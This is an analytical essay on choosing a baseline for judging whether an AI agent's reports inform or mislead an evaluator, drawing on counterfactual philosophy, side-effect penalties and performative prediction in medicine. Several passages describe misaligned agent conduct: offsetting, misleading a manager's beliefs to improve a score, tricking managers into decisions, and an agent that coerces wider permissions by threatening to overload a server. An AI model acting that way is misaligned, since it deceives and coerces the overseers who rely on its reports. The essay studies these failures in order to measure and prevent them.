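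This reply is convincing for routine work, where a short list of permissions covers most of what an agent might do. It is weaker when the agent discovers something the manager didn't foresee. Suppose most of the load comes from one account, which belongs to an attacker. Deleting that account may be the right repair, although the instructions forbid it. Someone would have to decide whether the deletion counts, and competent people may disagree. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two researchers at Scale AI independently judged whether agents had legitimately passed 39 tasks. The two agreed on 34, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

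Writing the assignment down in advance therefore makes the judgment harder to manipulate. But testing influence by accuracy was originally appealing because anyone could compute the result from the beliefs and the facts alone, and for an agent with a job to do, they also need to know what the job was.

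## Is there a fact about what would have happened without the agent?

Even when everyone agrees on what an agent's job was, they may disagree about what would have happened if it hadn't acted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company wants its customer records moved to a new database by Friday, and gives the job to an agent on Monday. On Wednesday the agent reports that the move is on schedule, and the manager's probability that it will finish on time rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If the move would have had a chance q of finishing on time without the agent's action, her expected improvement in accuracy is

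(0.3 − q)² − (0.9 − q)² = −0.72 + 1.2q.

The value of q depends on how we imagine the agent not acting. If the company had never deployed it, an engineer would have done the job, with a 70% chance of finishing by Friday. If the company had deployed it but it had done nothing all week, the engineer would have been busy elsewhere, because everyone would have assumed the agent was moving the records. The chance would then have been only 10%.

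We can also imagine smaller changes. The agent might do all its other work but send no report on Wednesday. The missing report would set off an alarm, and the engineer would pause the move for several hours to look for a fault, lowering the chance of finishing on time to 80%. Or the agent might send the report, but the manager might not open it. Then no alarm would go off, and the chance would be 90%.

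| What "not acting" means | Chance of finishing by Friday | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Built but never deployed | 0.7 | +0.12 |
| Deployed but idle all week | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| Idle for one step | 0.8 | +0.24 |
| Report sent but not read | 0.9 | +0.36 |

The manager's two beliefs are the same in every row, but the report counts as misleading her under one baseline and informing her under the other three. A fifth possible baseline is that nobody built the agent. The company might then have bought a competitor's agent, hired more engineers or kept its old database, and nobody could defend a precise value of q.

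The engineer matters so much because he would have replaced an agent the company never deployed, but not one it was relying on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. People also react to silence, so sending no report has different effects from sending one that nobody reads. Erasing an answer before anyone reads it is one way to fix the baseline, although people who know about the erasure may react to that too.

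### Which world is closest?

Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened a counterfactual. The most popular account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On this account, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds closest to ours where A happens.

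In 1973 Lewis proposed that the closest worlds are the most similar overall. Kit Fine objected with an example. If President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war.

Choosing the baseline by overall similarity would also make agents look ineffective. Suppose the agent finishes moving the records on time. A world where the agent stays idle and a lucky accident moves the records anyway is more like ours than a world where they never move. Using the lucky-accident world as the baseline would hide the outcome shift, and therefore the difference between the actual-outcome and no-action standards.

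Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the criteria for how close a world is to ours. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then matching our world exactly across as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. The short circuit no longer makes a world closer to ours, because it adds a small violation and achieves only approximate similarity.

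This ranking also favours worlds that match ours until shortly before the supposed event. In the closest world where the agent does nothing all week, the company probably still deploys it on Monday, so q is 0.1. The engineer would start the job only if the company's decision were different too.

People often imagine earlier events differently when they reason about such cases. The *Encyclopedia* describes a thrill-seeking friend sitting on the edge of a roof with no net below. It seems right that if your friend jumped, they would die. But your friend isn't suicidal, so it also seems right that if they had jumped, they would have set up a net first. Philosophers call the second line of reasoning backtracking. The manager backtracks if she says that the agent would have done nothing only if the company had given the job to the engineer. She then gets a q of 0.7, and the words "had not acted"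 don't rule out her interpretation.

Estimating q from records can cause a different confusion. Suppose the records are in the new database on Friday, and only the agent or the engineer could have moved them. If the agent didn't move them, the engineer did. But it doesn't follow that the engineer would have moved them if the agent hadn't. The *Encyclopedia* makes the same distinction with an imagined investigation that narrows Kennedy's possible killers to Oswald and a man called Jones. On that evidence, if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, Jones did, even though nobody else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't.

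There may also be no single closest world. Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* discusses Lewis's example of the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Stalnaker's original account required one answer to be right. His later account makes both answers indeterminate, while Lewis's makes both false. If the world with the engineer and the world with the idle agent are equally close, neither Stalnaker's later account nor Lewis's gives us a number to put into the Brier loss.

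### Using a chance when no outcome is settled

Even if we agree on exactly how the agent fails to act, there may be no fact about whether the move would have finished on time. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek considers a coin that nobody ever tosses. He argues that it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails, because nothing settles how a chance process would have turned out.

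A heavily biased coin doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose its chance of landing heads is 0.999999, and we accept the rule that whatever has such a high chance would happen. Then each of 100 million tosses would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of that is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule at least one toss would not land heads. This is a contradiction, so Hájek rejects the rule. According to quantum mechanics, almost every physical process has some tiny chance of a bizarre outcome, so he concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

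If Hájek is right, we can't usually say that a database would have gone down without a warning, but the no-action standard can still use the chance that it would have. Hájek counts "if A had happened, C would have had a probability of p" as true if p was the chance of C given A at a "fork time", a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A, when things could have gone either way. The q in the manager's case is a chance of this kind, so Hájek's argument doesn't undermine the formula for her expected improvement.

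The choice of fork time can change the verdict, though. Suppose that on the previous Friday there was a 50% chance that the company would give the job to the engineer, and a 1% chance that it would deploy the agent and the agent would stay idle. Given that the agent doesn't act, the chance of finishing the move on time is

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1) / 0.51 ≈ 0.69,

so the expected improvement is about +0.11. Once the company has deployed the agent on Monday, the only way for it not to act is to stay idle. The chance is then 0.1, and the expected improvement is −0.60. Hájek accepts some vagueness about the fork time. He suggests as a rule of thumb that we often imagine a time when the supposed event was most likely, which here favours the previous Friday. Lewis's preference for a late change favours Monday.

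Some philosophers think there is a settled fact about what would have happened without the agent. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that basic facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. Hájek rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*. The dispute makes little difference to scoring an agent, because even on Stefánsson's view these facts are unobservable, so a developer would still have to estimate a chance.

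Chances are also more useful than settled outcomes for claims about the distant future. Lindner and colleagues note that many real environments are chaotic, so a small disturbance can completely change their later state. Suppose the company's website has a 70% chance of being up at noon on a given day next year, whatever the agent does this week. By then, the histories with and without the agent may have diverged so far that the two outcomes are independent. If so, the outcomes would differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). For a belief that rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the actual-outcome and no-action verdicts would differ by 1.20 in each of those cases, even though the agent made the website no more or less reliable. If we compare chances instead, the outcome shift is zero.

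Not everything would have been different without the agent. Gundersen and Kallestrup (2023) observe that a small change to the past can have dramatic effects while leaving many other facts as they were. Nothing the agent does on Wednesday can change whether a backup finished on Tuesday.

### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers who want agents to avoid unnecessary damage also have to define inaction. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

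total reward = task reward − β × distance from a baseline state,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines by training agents in small simulated grids.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. With two of the three measures of distance, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. If the person had eaten it, that would have been an irreversible change from the starting state, and the agent was penalized for any such change, whoever caused it.

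The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Under this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, since the person would have eaten it anyway. Another grid has a vase that will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With five of the eight penalties tested, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so letting it break reduced the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

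The stepwise inaction baseline removes only the agent's latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back. Every penalty that used this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. To detect delayed damage, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will later break it, the method compares two futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it, and assumes the agent stays idle afterwards in both.

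These failures take a different form when we judge beliefs. An agent under an impact penalty gains by moving the actual world towards the baseline. When we compare a manager's beliefs with a baseline, the agent gains by moving her beliefs towards it, without having to change the world. With a starting-state baseline, the agent would gain by convincing her that nobody had eaten the sushi, and would have no reason to take it. With an inaction baseline, it would gain by convincing her that the repaired booking service is still broken, which is the equivalent of offsetting.

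The stepwise baseline handles finished work better. If the agent completes a repair on Tuesday and reports it on Wednesday, removing Wednesday's action leaves the repair in place, and the report counts as true. But the stepwise baseline, like erasure, also leaves any earlier sabotage in place.

For unfinished work, we also have to decide whether the agent resumes after the missing step. The 80% chance in the table assumes that the agent skips the report and then continues moving the records. If it stopped permanently on Wednesday, the engineer would take over a half-finished move, perhaps with a 40% chance of finishing on time. The expected improvement would then be −0.24 instead of +0.24.

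Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which stopping halfway gives a misleading baseline. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the baseline assumes that the agent stops right after opening the door, we blame it for a broken vase even if it always closes the door. Similarly, suppose the agent takes the customer records offline for an hour to copy them, and truthfully says that customers will have access on Friday. If the baseline assumes that the agent stops during that hour, the agent's statement counts as false.

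The problem is worst for agents that have to act continuously. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since coffee would spill in the crash anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The same problem arises for an agent that controls the cooling in a server room, where the servers would overheat if it stopped. At every step, the servers will fail tonight in the world where the agent stops for good. Judged against that world, a false alarm that raises the manager's estimate of the probability of server failure from 0.3 to 0.9 would improve her accuracy by 0.48 every night, although the servers never actually fail.

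Krakovna and colleagues could calculate these baselines because their grids include an action that does nothing, and they had a perfect model of what would follow from it. In later slides, Krakovna (2019) listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. An office has no obvious equivalent of a do-nothing action, because an agent that stops responding may still have a file locked or keep a colleague waiting for its answer.

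### Claims about something that would not exist

Some claims have no truth value in a baseline because the thing they describe doesn't exist there. Suppose the manager's probability for the claim "the agent's report is correct" rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If the company had never deployed the agent, there would be no report, so the claim would be neither true nor false. Counting it as false gives a score of −0.72, counting it as true gives +0.48, and leaving it out gives no score, so we can't solve the problem by choosing a value for convenience.

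We can't usefully bring the report into the baseline by asking whether it would have been correct if the agent had written it without ever existing. That premise is impossible, and the standard theories of counterfactuals make every counterfactual with an impossible premise true. On those theories, it is true both that the report would have been correct and that it would have been wrong.

We can often rewrite the claim. If the report says that the old database contains 400 duplicate records, we can score the manager's belief about the duplicates instead of her belief about the report, because the duplicates exist whether or not anyone reports them.

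Rewriting works less well for claims about the agent's own work. "The agent's program runs on our servers without errors" is about a program that wouldn't exist without the agent. We could ask about the program the engineer would have written instead, but that would score the manager's belief about one program against the quality of another. These claims are common, because an evaluator who approves or rejects an agent's work regularly forms beliefs about that work. They do have a subject in the baseline where the agent does its work and the manager doesn't read the report.

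### What a causal model settles

A defender of the no-action standard could reply that these problems come from asking a vague question in ordinary language. A causal model can make the question exact. It contains variables, which stand for events or facts, and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened under a different action, we set the variable for the action to a new value, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

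For the customer records, the model needs one variable for whether the company deploys the agent and another for whether the agent works. The engineer does the job only if the company doesn't deploy the agent. The chance of finishing is 0.9 if the agent works, 0.7 if the engineer does the job, and 0.1 if neither does. If we set deployment to "no", the engineer does the job and the chance is 0.7. If we set the agent's work to "no", the agent is still deployed, so the engineer stays busy and the chance is 0.1. Each calculation has a definite answer, but we still have to choose which variable to change.

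A simulator can even settle what would have happened. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which a single number, the random seed, determines every chance event. An analyst can rerun an episode with the same seed, change one thing and see what follows.

Keeping the seed the same also fits a common intuition about luck. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, because we assume the coin would have landed the same way. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such cases.

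It is harder to say from the records whether luck would have been the same. In one model, a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, represents the week's luck. The agent finishes on time if the number is below 0.9, and the engineer would finish on time if it is below 0.7. In a second model, the agent and the engineer each have a separate number. Both models predict that agents finish on time in 90% of weeks and engineers in 70%. We can't use records of past moves to distinguish the models, because only the agent or the engineer does the job in any given week.

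The two models can still lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the baseline is that the company never deployed the agent, and the agent's move fails. With shared luck, the number was at least 0.9, so the engineer would have failed too and the manager's accuracy fell by 0.72. With separate luck, the engineer would still have had a 70% chance, so the manager's expected improvement is +0.12. If the move succeeds, the improvement is +0.21 with shared luck and still +0.12 with separate luck. The average over many weeks is +0.12 under both models. The assumption about luck therefore matters when judging a single report after the outcome is known, but not when averaging over many similar reports.

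Déletang and colleagues leave the analyst to choose the variables and write the equations. In our example, someone has to decide whether a missing report sets off an alarm and whether the engineer would notice an idle agent. These assumptions are claims about what would happen, and the *Encyclopedia* notes a debate over whether we can understand such equations without already relying on counterfactuals. The model is still useful because people can dispute the assumptions one at a time and check some of them. For example, the company can look up how often its engineers finished similar moves on time. If it writes the model down before the agent starts, nobody can choose a flattering baseline afterwards.

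### Verdicts that hold for every reasonable baseline

We may not need to agree on one baseline. Under the midpoint rule, the verdict is robust if every reasonable baseline puts the event's chance on the same side of the midpoint between the old and new probabilities. In the manager's case, the midpoint is 0.6 and the chances run from 0.1 to 0.9, so the verdict isn't robust. Her scores differ by up to

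2 × (p₁ − p₀) × (highest q − lowest q) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

A more cautious report wouldn't have helped. Any rise from 0.3 puts the midpoint above 0.3, so it reduces the manager's accuracy in the baseline where q is 0.1. Any fall reduces it in the other three. In general, if the baselines lie on both sides of the evaluator's old belief, no change of belief is a robust improvement. If they all lie on one side, a small enough change in that direction is always a robust improvement.

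The test depends on which baselines count as reasonable. If we leave out the idle week, the chances run from 0.7 to 0.9, and any rise from 0.3 becomes a robust improvement. One reason to leave it out is that nobody deploys an agent to do nothing, so the company never chose between a working agent and an idle one. A reason to include it is that agents sometimes stall, and a company that has given its engineer other work needs to know what happens then. The reason for leaving it out seems stronger when judging how a working agent's report affected the manager's beliefs, and the reason for including it seems stronger when deciding how far to rely on the agent.

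## How have medicine and public policy chosen the reference world for their predictions?

Hospitals and public employment services have long had to choose a reference world, because they use predictions to decide who gets a treatment or a place on a training course, and those decisions change the predicted outcomes. They usually have far more records to work with than a company that has just deployed an agent.

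### Patients who looked safe because doctors treated them

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often. A hospital that relied on the model would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

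The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The project still chose logistic regression, because nobody could inspect the networks to see what else they had learned. Logistic regression had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

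That repair replaced a weight measured from the records with one based on judgment, because the records mostly showed how asthma patients fared in hospital and the new weight had to reflect how they would fare at home.

Whether the model needed repairing depends on who uses it. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model a good one for health insurers, but not for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die given the care they actually get, so the actual-outcome standard fits. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen if the patient went home instead.

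The doctor also has to decide how much of the patient's care to leave out of her reference world. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. They have already done so by the time the doctor sees them, so her reference world should keep the early arrival and remove only the admission. An official planning a campaign to make people seek help sooner would instead need a reference world in which they arrived late.

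### A high-risk label that keeps people out of training

An accurate prediction can also do harm if it helps cause the outcome it predicts. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), describe a case based on a system in Austria. An algorithm predicts which newly unemployed people will stay unemployed long-term, and caseworkers use its scores to allocate scarce places on training courses. Some officials would give the places to people at moderate risk because they think training is wasted on those at high risk. Under that policy, people labelled high-risk miss the training and stay unemployed, which confirms the prediction.

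In earlier work with Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses, even though they stood to gain the most. Giving the places to high-risk workers would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. No one could have learned this from the algorithm's scores alone, since a person may score high because nothing would help them or because they have never been offered help.

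These cases show why it is ambiguous to call a prediction accurate because it matches the observed outcome. The pneumonia model matches the old records, but its predictions for asthma patients would fail once doctors acted on them. The unemployment model would match outcomes both before and after caseworkers started using it, but afterwards partly because it had kept people out of training.

### Why not announce a forecast that stays correct?

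One remedy is to choose a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Zezulka and Genin think this is a mistake when the forecast is meant to guide a decision. In the pneumonia case, doctors send asthma patients home if the predicted risk is low, and many die, but give them intensive care if it is high, and few die. To be correct, the forecaster would have to predict a middling risk and hope that doctors, unsure how to respond, treat patients in a way that leads to a middling death rate.

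In an invented example, asthma patients have a 20% chance of dying if they stay at home and a 5% chance if they are admitted to hospital. The share that doctors admit rises with the announced risk, from none at zero to all at 20%.

| Announced risk | Share admitted | Share who die |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the risk under past care | 25% | 16.3% |
| 11.4%, the fixed point | 57% | 11.4% |
| 20%, the risk at home | 100% | 5% |

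Only the fixed-point prediction matches the death rate observed after doctors respond to it, but more than twice as many patients die as when doctors are told the risk patients would face at home. The at-home prediction looks four times too high because doctors who hear it prevent most of the deaths.

Zezulka and Genin also reject Perdomo's suggestion that forecasters should steer people towards good outcomes. They imagine modellers who know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk, and so label more unemployed women there as moderate-risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift in scores, begin to distrust them, and reserve places for people labelled low-risk instead, who are more often men. Steering also requires someone to settle the goal in advance, but officials may want predictions precisely because they disagree about it.

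### One prediction for each action

Zezulka and Genin blame the trouble on an unclear sentence. "This patient is high risk" could mean several things to someone deciding whether to intervene:

| Meaning | Risk without the intervention | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, whatever you do | low | low |
| Low risk, unless you intervene | low | high |
| High risk, whatever you do | high | high |
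| High risk, unless you intervene | high | low |

An ordinary statistical forecast estimates a patient's risk if everyone proceeds as usual. Doctors hear that an asthma patient is at low risk and take it to mean that the risk is low whatever they do. Caseworkers can make the same mistake with a worker at high risk.

The remedy is to predict the potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each available action. Let D be 1 if the doctor admits the patient and 0 if she doesn't. Let Y1 be the outcome if she admits the patient and Y0 the outcome if she doesn't. The observed outcome is then

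Y = Y1·D + Y0·(1 − D).

When D is 1, the second term disappears and only Y1 is observed. An ordinary forecast of Y has to predict both what the doctor will do and what will follow. For asthma patients, D was nearly always 1, so the forecast was close to Y1, and people mistook it for Y0. With my invented numbers, the model would instead give 20% at home and 5% in hospital, and both would remain correct whichever the doctor chose.

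Having both predictions also helps people who disagree about what to aim for. An official who wants to help the worst-off can look for workers with poor prospects without training, while one who wants the most jobs per training place can look for the largest difference between the two predictions. Each can also work out what the other's policy would achieve, which they couldn't do from a list of recommended names.

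The proposal assumes that announcing the predictions can change D but not Y0 or Y1. Zezulka and Genin can think of only two ways this could fail. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent and give worse care, or a patient who overhears the prediction might become so alarmed that treatment works less well. They consider both effects unlikely if the decision-maker doesn't also provide the treatment and either keeps the predictions private or shares them sensitively.

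These conditions fit a caseworker who sends people to courses that somebody else teaches. They fit a small hospital less well, because one doctor there may both admit patients and treat them. The assumption can also fail when many people are treated. If the predictions lead a hospital to admit far more patients, its intensive care unit fills up and Y1 gets worse for every patient admitted. A training course likewise helps less when all its graduates apply for the same few jobs. Acting on a single prediction barely changes these outcomes, but a policy of acting on thousands could make most of the predictions wrong.

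### What good performance after deployment shows

Hospitals often check whether a model still predicts well once doctors are using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can pass this check even when using it harms patients.

In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It trains a model to predict who will survive for six months, and stops giving radiotherapy to patients who are unlikely to. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating only the patients who don't benefit from it.

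To add numbers to the example, suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment because survival now differs more between the two groups. Its average Brier loss also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, because deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours have become more predictable.

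Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. After deployment, it treats only patients on one side of a threshold.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | A higher AUC means | A lower AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | nobody | harm | benefit |
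| Patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at low risk | nobody | benefit | harm |
| Patients at low risk | everyone | harm | benefit |

The first row includes the medical version of a successful warning. If doctors start giving a drug to people at high risk of a heart attack and the drug works, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model becomes worse at separating people who have heart attacks from people who don't. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks. The table doesn't cover the pneumonia case, because doctors there were already treating patients with and without asthma differently.

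Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, gives a different signal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either their treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the change neither helped nor harmed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive but only 20% do, so the calibration failure reveals a change. Calibration would also fail if the model had led doctors to save lives, so a failure can show a hospital that something changed but not whether the change was good.

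They recommend measuring patients' health instead of the model's accuracy. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and compare how their patients fare with how other doctors' patients do. Comparing patients before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, since other policies may have changed in the meantime.

### Checking predictions about a world that nobody saw

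A trial shows whether using a model helps, but not whether its predictions for each action are accurate. Doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, so comparing the predictions for untreated patients with what happened to them is not a reliable check.

Suppose 100 very ill people and 100 less ill people are waiting for a transplant. Surgeons operate on 80 of the very ill and 20 of the less ill. Among the untreated patients, 12 of the 20 very ill and 16 of the 80 less ill die, an overall death rate of 28%. But if nobody had received a transplant, we would expect 60% of the very ill and 20% of the less ill to die, or 40% overall.

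We can correct for this by giving each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by their chance of remaining untreated. That chance was 20% for very ill patients, so each untreated one counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. It was 80% for less ill patients, so each untreated one counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted number of deaths is 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 out of 200, which gives the correct death rate of 40%. The same weights correct the Brier loss. A model that predicts risks of 60% and 20% for the two groups has an average loss of 0.176 among the untreated patients before weighting and 0.20 after.

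Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend this method to treatments that can begin at any time. To test a prediction about life without a transplant, they follow each patient's record only until that patient receives one. They then weight the remaining records by the inverse of the chance of having got that far untreated, given the patient's medical history. The method requires several assumptions:

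- Among patients with the same recorded history, doctors' choices are unrelated to how each patient would have fared under the strategy being tested.
- A patient who went untreated had the outcome that "no treatment" refers to, so the phrase has to mean something definite.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of following the strategy.
- The model that estimates the weights is correct.

In the researchers' simulations, the obvious check made a correct model look worse than one that gave everybody the average risk. Weighting removed this error. When the researchers deliberately violated the assumptions, the weighted results were also biased, but less biased than those of the obvious check in 58 of 64 comparisons.

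They also applied the method to 43,190 people who had joined the US waiting list for a liver. On average, their models predicted a 54.1% risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years without a transplant, and 11.7% with one. Compared with giving everyone the average risk, the predictions of risk without a transplant reduced the Brier loss by 66.8%, while those of risk with one reduced it by only 12.0%, a difference that a single accuracy figure wouldn't have shown.

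Weighting can't help when nobody went untreated. If doctors had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the weight for an asthma patient at home would be one divided by zero. If they had sent home one in 500, that one patient would stand for 500, and the estimated risk would depend almost entirely on whether he lived. He might also have looked unusually healthy in a way his doctor noticed but didn't record. Keogh and van Geloven advise considering only treatment strategies that a large enough group has followed. A hospital could create the missing cases by randomly sending some patients home, but Caruana and colleagues note that this usually isn't ethical.

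### Scoring projections whose assumptions failed

Epidemic modellers often can't reweight their cases, because there is only one epidemic. They distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenario projections, which predict what would happen under stated assumptions. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* says health departments need to make this distinction.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from several teams, usually for four scenarios at a time. A set might pair high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. The scenarios couldn't all come true, so scoring all of them against the actual epidemic would have penalised teams for assumptions they had been told to make.

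Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored only the projections whose assumptions had roughly held. They first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant had reached half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. Such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection on average. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenarios closest to the country's actual vaccination rates and variants, weighting two scenarios equally where both were plausible. This left 292 weeks to score, and 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

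The combined projections had ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. They contained it 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, so the projections were overconfident. Individual teams' ranges typically contained it only 40% to 42% of the time. On a score that penalises wide ranges as well as misses, the combined projections beat the assumption that nothing would change by 39% to 58%. They did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data.

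Howerton and colleagues also tested their method. If it picked the right scenarios and the models were well calibrated, the projections it selected should have scored better than the ones it left out. That happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, projections were sometimes accurate only because errors cancelled out, such as a mistaken assumption about vaccines and a mistake in the model. They suggest that rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred would be a better test. They also acknowledge that choosing the scenarios afterwards may make the projections look more accurate than they were.

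This method accounts for influence that changes which scenarios are realistic. In 2022, the hub's projections helped persuade US officials to recommend new booster vaccines for a wide range of ages. If that recommendation made a low-uptake scenario unrealistic, the researchers could drop the scenario without counting it as a mistake. They would still count errors caused by reactions that weren't part of any scenario, such as people staying at home after reading an alarming projection.

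### From patients to evaluators

An agent can also give its evaluator one prediction for each action the evaluator could take. When it finds disk errors, it could tell the manager that the database has a 99% chance of going down this week if she does nothing and a 2% chance if she orders a new disk. Ordering the disk makes neither prediction false. She also learns what her decision will change, which she wouldn't learn from a forecast of what will happen or of what would happen if she never read the report.

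Those "do nothing" predictions can be checked for routine work. If a company has thousands of similar disks and its managers sometimes ignore warnings, it could use Keogh and van Geloven's method to estimate how accurate the predictions are. It would need to record whatever influenced the managers' choices, including how persuasively the agent had presented the warning. The method would not work for a one-off job, such as moving all the customer records to a new database, because the company would have no similar cases to reweight.

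Medical studies also usually compare a few named treatments, whereas an agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices during a job has over a million possible courses of action. Each has its own potential outcome, and nobody will observe most of them. The meaning of "no treatment" is usually clearer in medicine too. A patient without a transplant stays on the waiting list, but a company without an agent might have given the job to an engineer or left it undone.

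A company could avoid some of these problems by copying the cluster-randomised trial. It would give the agent to some randomly chosen managers and compare how often their databases and the other managers' databases went down. This would show whether the agent was worth having without anyone choosing a reference world for the managers' beliefs. But because the trial wouldn't measure those beliefs, it wouldn't test the agent's honesty, and an agent that tricked managers into good decisions would do well.

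The assumption that predictions don't change the potential outcomes is much less safe for agents. A pneumonia model doesn't treat anyone, but an agent often makes predictions about things it controls. Suppose an agent tells a manager that a server will fail this week unless she gives the agent wider permissions, and it intends to overload the server if she refuses. Its prediction is accurate for each of her choices, but it is a threat that looks like a warning. Data from past cases wouldn't reveal the threat, because the servers would have failed whenever a manager refused.

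## Can the standard be repaired?

An agent that threatens to overload a server makes accurate predictions because it controls the server. A repaired standard would give agents no reason to change the world to improve their scores, leave the evaluator with true beliefs about the actual world, and still work for an agent whose job is to change something. Erasing answers before anyone reads them meets the first requirement for systems that only make forecasts. Path-specific objectives, which block some of the routes from an agent's action to its reward, partly meet the third. Six other repairs involve different compromises.

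### Scoring only what the agent cannot change

The actual-outcome and no-action standards agree whenever the agent doesn't change the facts, so the simplest repair is to test its influence only on claims whose truth it can't affect. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant, paid for winning them over, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

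| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, which estimates how accurate the others would have been without a persuader. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when informing people and when misleading them, so a measure of persuasiveness would have ranked it higher either way. The change in accuracy from the 70.2% baseline distinguishes informing from misleading. But it is coarser than Brier loss because it misses changes in confidence when people keep the same answer.

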